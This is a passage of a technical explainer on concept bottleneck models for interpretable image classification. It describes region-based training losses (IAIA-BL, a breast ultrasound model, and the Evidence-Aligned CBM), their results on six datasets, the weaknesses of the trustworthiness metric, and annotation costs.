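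In medicine, the marks usually come from radiologists. *IAIA-BL* (2021) describes a model that classifies the margin, or edge, of a mass in a mammogram by comparing it with learned prototypes. The model's loss penalises matches outside the area a radiologist marked as relevant to the margin. According to *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), only 30 of the images had these detailed marks.

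Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, get by with a single outline of the lesion per image. They derive two zones from it. Concepts about shape, margin and echo pattern belong to the lesion itself, while shadowing and enhancement belong to a band just beneath it. For a concept with activation map $A$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and a zone $Z$, the two losses are

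$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\ 0.1 - (\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{mass}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_p A(p)\, Z(p)}{\sum_p A(p)}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the average activations inside and outside the zone. The first loss is zero when the inside average is at least 0.1 higher than the outside average, and the second falls as the zone's share of the total activation grows.

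The share of activation inside the correct zone rose from 15% to 82% for lesion concepts and from 10% to 59% for the band. The diagnosis AUC rose from 0.869 to 0.892, and the average concept AUC rose from 0.741 to 0.771. Both AUC gains are smaller than the plain CBM's standard deviation across the five test splits.

Because shape and margin share a zone, the losses can't ensure that a margin score depends on the margin. Tonmoy and colleagues caution that activation in the right zone is no substitute for a correct concept.

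They also tested less accurate outlines by shrinking the ones used in training. Even with the strongest shrinking, 84% of the activation for lesion concepts lay inside the true lesion, slightly more than with the original outlines. But shrunken outlines still lie within the lesion, so this test doesn't cover outlines drawn around the wrong tissue, which could do much more damage.

### The Evidence-Aligned CBM

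The Evidence-Aligned CBM (EA-CBM) by Yan and colleagues applies region labels directly to the numbers that make up a concept score. CLIP's image encoder produces a feature vector $F(p)$ at each position $p$ of a 16 by 16 grid. Each concept $j$ has a filter $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$, which give an evidence map $e_j$. The concept score is the map's average:

$$e_j(p) = w_j^\top F(p) + b_j, \qquad z_j = \frac{1}{256} \sum_p e_j(p).$$

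A linear label predictor rescales the concept scores and uses them to predict the label. Users can see exactly how much each grid position adds to a concept score. The model needs marked regions only during training, when three losses use them.

Region-filter matching teaches the model which concept a region belongs to. Let $r_j$ be the average feature vector inside the region marked for concept $j$. The loss compares it with the filters of all concepts that have a label for the image:

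$$L_{\text{match}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(r_j, w_j)/0.12\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(r_j, w_k)/0.12\big)}.$$

The loss is low when the region resembles its own concept's filter more than any other concept's filter. This works well for telling a wing from a beak. But "black wing" and "solid wing" can both be true of the same pixels, so their filters compete for the same feature vector and the loss can't be close to zero for both.

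Spatial grounding teaches the model where the evidence should be. Write $\tilde{e}_j = e_j - b_j$ for the evidence without the constant, and $\text{softplus}(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$, a smooth function that is near 0 for very negative $t$ and grows with $t$. Then

$$L_{\text{grnd}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\, \underset{\text{inside}}{\text{mean}}\ \text{softplus}\big(-\tilde{e}_j/0.2\big) + \underset{\text{outside}}{\text{mean}}\ \text{softplus}\big(\tilde{e}_j/0.2\big) \Big].$$

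The loss is lower when evidence for the concept is positive inside the marked region and negative outside it. The two areas are averaged separately, so a region as small as an eye counts as much as the whole background.

The third loss uses matched perturbations. A feature vector located on the wing can contain information from the head, so evidence can appear on the wing without depending on the wing itself. To address this, the method replaces the target region with a mixture of blurred image, column averages and noise, and does the same to control regions elsewhere on the object. The controls are other marked parts of similar size or shifted copies of the target region.

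Let $\Delta_{\text{tar}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ be the resulting changes in the concept score, and let $s(u) = \text{softplus}(0.25 - u)$, which shrinks as $u$ grows. For one control region, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pert}} = s(\Delta_{\text{ctrl}} - \Delta_{\text{tar}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s(-\Delta_{\text{tar}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \psi(\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}),$$

where $\psi$ grows with the size of the change in either direction. Suppose that altering the wing lowers the score for "black wing" by 1.0 and altering the belly lowers it by 0.3. The first term is then $s(0.7) = 0.49$. If altering the belly also lowered the score by 1.0, the term would be $s(0) = 0.83$. The second term rewards a fall when the target changes, and the third keeps the score steady when a control changes.

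### Results on six datasets

Yan and colleagues compared EA-CBM with twelve other CBMs. Besides the birds, FunnyBirds, Pascal-Part and celebrity faces (CelebA), they used PACO-LVIS, which marks parts of everyday objects, and MonuMAI, in which experts drew boxes around architectural elements of buildings. The table gives trustworthiness scores. For the last column, only 5% of the training images had concept labels and marked regions, and the rest had only class labels.

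| Dataset | Best other CBM | EA-CBM | EA-CBM without region losses | EA-CBM, 5% annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 56.0 | 83.2 | 39.9 | 68.8 |
| Pascal-Part | 59.5 | 89.7 | 35.6 | 80.9 |
| MonuMAI | 64.5 | 91.0 | 49.2 | 67.9 |
| FunnyBirds | 88.2 | 99.4 | 33.2 | 98.4 |
| CUB | 56.2 | 98.4 | 17.8 | 85.5 |
| CelebA | 91.3 | 99.9 | 64.8 | 99.8 |

EA-CBM scored 8.6 to 42.2 points above the best other model. In single-run comparisons, removing the region losses lowered its score by 35.1 to 80.6 points. With 5% of the images annotated, it still beat the best other model on every dataset, by 3.4 to 29.3 points.

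Without region losses, EA-CBM scored below the best other model on all six datasets, so its improvement comes from the region labels, not from having evidence maps. Most of the other models trained without such labels, so the gap between their scores and those of EA-CBM with region losses mainly reflects the benefit of the labels. The model by Colamonaco and colleagues did use marked regions to train its segmentation network, and it scored between 46 and 73.

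EA-CBM's task accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of the best CBM's on all six datasets, but this result depends on the encoder. With an older convolutional version of CLIP, EA-CBM identified only 54.3% of the birds, compared with 68.9% for the prototype model by Huang and colleagues.

### What the trustworthiness score rewards

On five of the datasets, where images are 224 pixels wide, a map counts as correct if a 90-by-90-pixel window around its peak touches the marked region, so the peak can be up to 45 pixels away from the region. For a 20-by-20-pixel region, which covers less than 1% of the image, a randomly placed peak would count as correct about 24% of the time. The bird test is stricter because the window must contain the marked point itself.

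The score also measures almost exactly what the grounding loss trains. For EA-CBM, the Grad-CAM map is the positive part of $\tilde{e}_j$, and the loss pushes that same quantity up inside the region and down outside. A high score on new images shows that the model has learned to place positive evidence where people would mark it, but it is not an independent test of grounding.

Negative evidence can go unnoticed. In an invented example, the wing covers 16 of the 256 positions and each has $\tilde{e}_j = 4$, for a total of 64. If each of the other 240 positions has −0.2, they add −48 and the average is 0.06. If each has −0.4, they add −96 and the average is −0.13. The positive part of the map is identical in both cases, but the background changes the sign of the score (leaving out the constant). The grounding loss is lower in the second case.

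In a more direct test, Yan and colleagues filled the target region with a uniform colour and checked whether the concept score fell more than when they filled another part of the object. The bird results show how much location and dependence can differ.

| Region losses used | Trustworthiness score | Target removal lowers the score more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 66.3% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6% |
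| Matched perturbations | 23.5 | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1% |

Matching and grounding moved the evidence in the maps almost perfectly onto the marked parts, but the scores depended on those parts hardly more than before. Matched perturbations did the opposite, making the scores depend more on the marked parts while moving the evidence in the maps much less. Someone comparing only the maps would therefore choose the second row over the third.

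The removal test is also similar to what one of the losses trains, so a network could pass it by learning to lower a score whenever the wing in the image is damaged, without learning to recognise the wing's colour. Using a different fill from the one in training makes this less likely, but a better check would be to change the wing's colour, as Bader and colleagues did for bird parts in SUB.

Removing the target lowered EA-CBM's scores by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. On PACO-LVIS, Pascal-Part and MonuMAI, removing the target had a larger average effect relative to the controls in the model by Colamonaco and colleagues than in EA-CBM. However, that model's scores fell more for the target than for the controls in fewer cases (65% to 85%, compared with 78% to 96% for EA-CBM).

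### Looking in the right place

A model can use the right region and still predict the wrong concepts from it. On the birds, EA-CBM had a trustworthiness score of 98.4 but a mean average precision of only 32.1% for its concepts. Mean average precision measures how well a concept's scores rank images that show the concept above images that don't. A random ranking would get roughly 10% here, since about a tenth of the attributes are present in a typical photograph.

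Noisy labels probably account for some of the low precision, since the labels come from individual crowdworkers and none of the other twelve models did better. But label noise can't explain why the region losses made little difference. Precision on the bird dataset was 32.8% without the region losses and 32.0% with them in the matching run. On the other five datasets, the losses changed precision by at most 2.5 points.

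This would be expected if concepts occur together in the same way in the training and test images, because predicting a wing concept from the wing instead of the head then doesn't improve results on an ordinary test. Region training should help on birds with unusual combinations of concepts, so a test of it needs images of such birds. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also notes that accurate segmentation alone doesn't make a CBM reliable.

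### The cost of marking regions

People may not need to mark much. Five percent of the bird training images is 200 photographs. With 15 body parts in each, people would have to mark at most 3,000 points. A fixed list links each attribute to its part, so "black wing" and "striped wing" need no separate marks. Labelling the same photographs for all 28 groups of attributes takes 5,600 answers, so labelling the concepts is the larger job.

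Cutting the concept labels also does more harm than cutting the marked regions. When Yan and colleagues reduced both kinds of annotation to 5%, mean average precision fell from 32.0% to 23.0% on the birds and from 81.5% to 47.2% on the buildings. When they reduced only the marked regions, it fell to 31.9% on the birds and 77.2% on the buildings. A team with a limited budget could therefore label concepts widely and mark regions on a small sample.

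Medical images are more expensive to mark because the work requires a specialist. Tonmoy and colleagues use one outline per lesion because they consider a separate outline for every concept seldom feasible.

Software can't yet replace the marks in every case. Ramachandram tried to find bird parts by grouping similar patches, then using a few marked images to match the groups to named parts. The largest weight was on the right part only 11% to 21% of the time, and some groups covered branches or fences.

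### Concepts without a region

Some concepts have no region to mark. Yan and colleagues marked no region for 34 of the 312 bird attributes because these attributes describe the size, shape or main colour of the whole bird. They also marked none for the face concepts "bald", "blurry" and "young". The region losses don't apply to these concepts, which can still depend on any part of the image.

Experts may also disagree about which concepts are local. Ramachandram gives only size and shape a separate path that can use the whole bird, so the model has to predict the bird's main colour from a single body part. On a chest X-ray, radiologists judge whether the heart is enlarged by comparing it with the width of the chest, so an outline of the heart would leave out the chest width.

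A similar problem is that EA-CBM's region losses and the trustworthiness score cover only concepts that are present. If a bird has white wings, no loss encourages the model to use the wing region when it predicts that "black wing" is absent. The bird data also mark the wing in that photograph, so adding this supervision would require no extra annotation. The formulas for the ultrasound losses, by contrast, apply to every concept in a zone, whether or not the lesion shows it.
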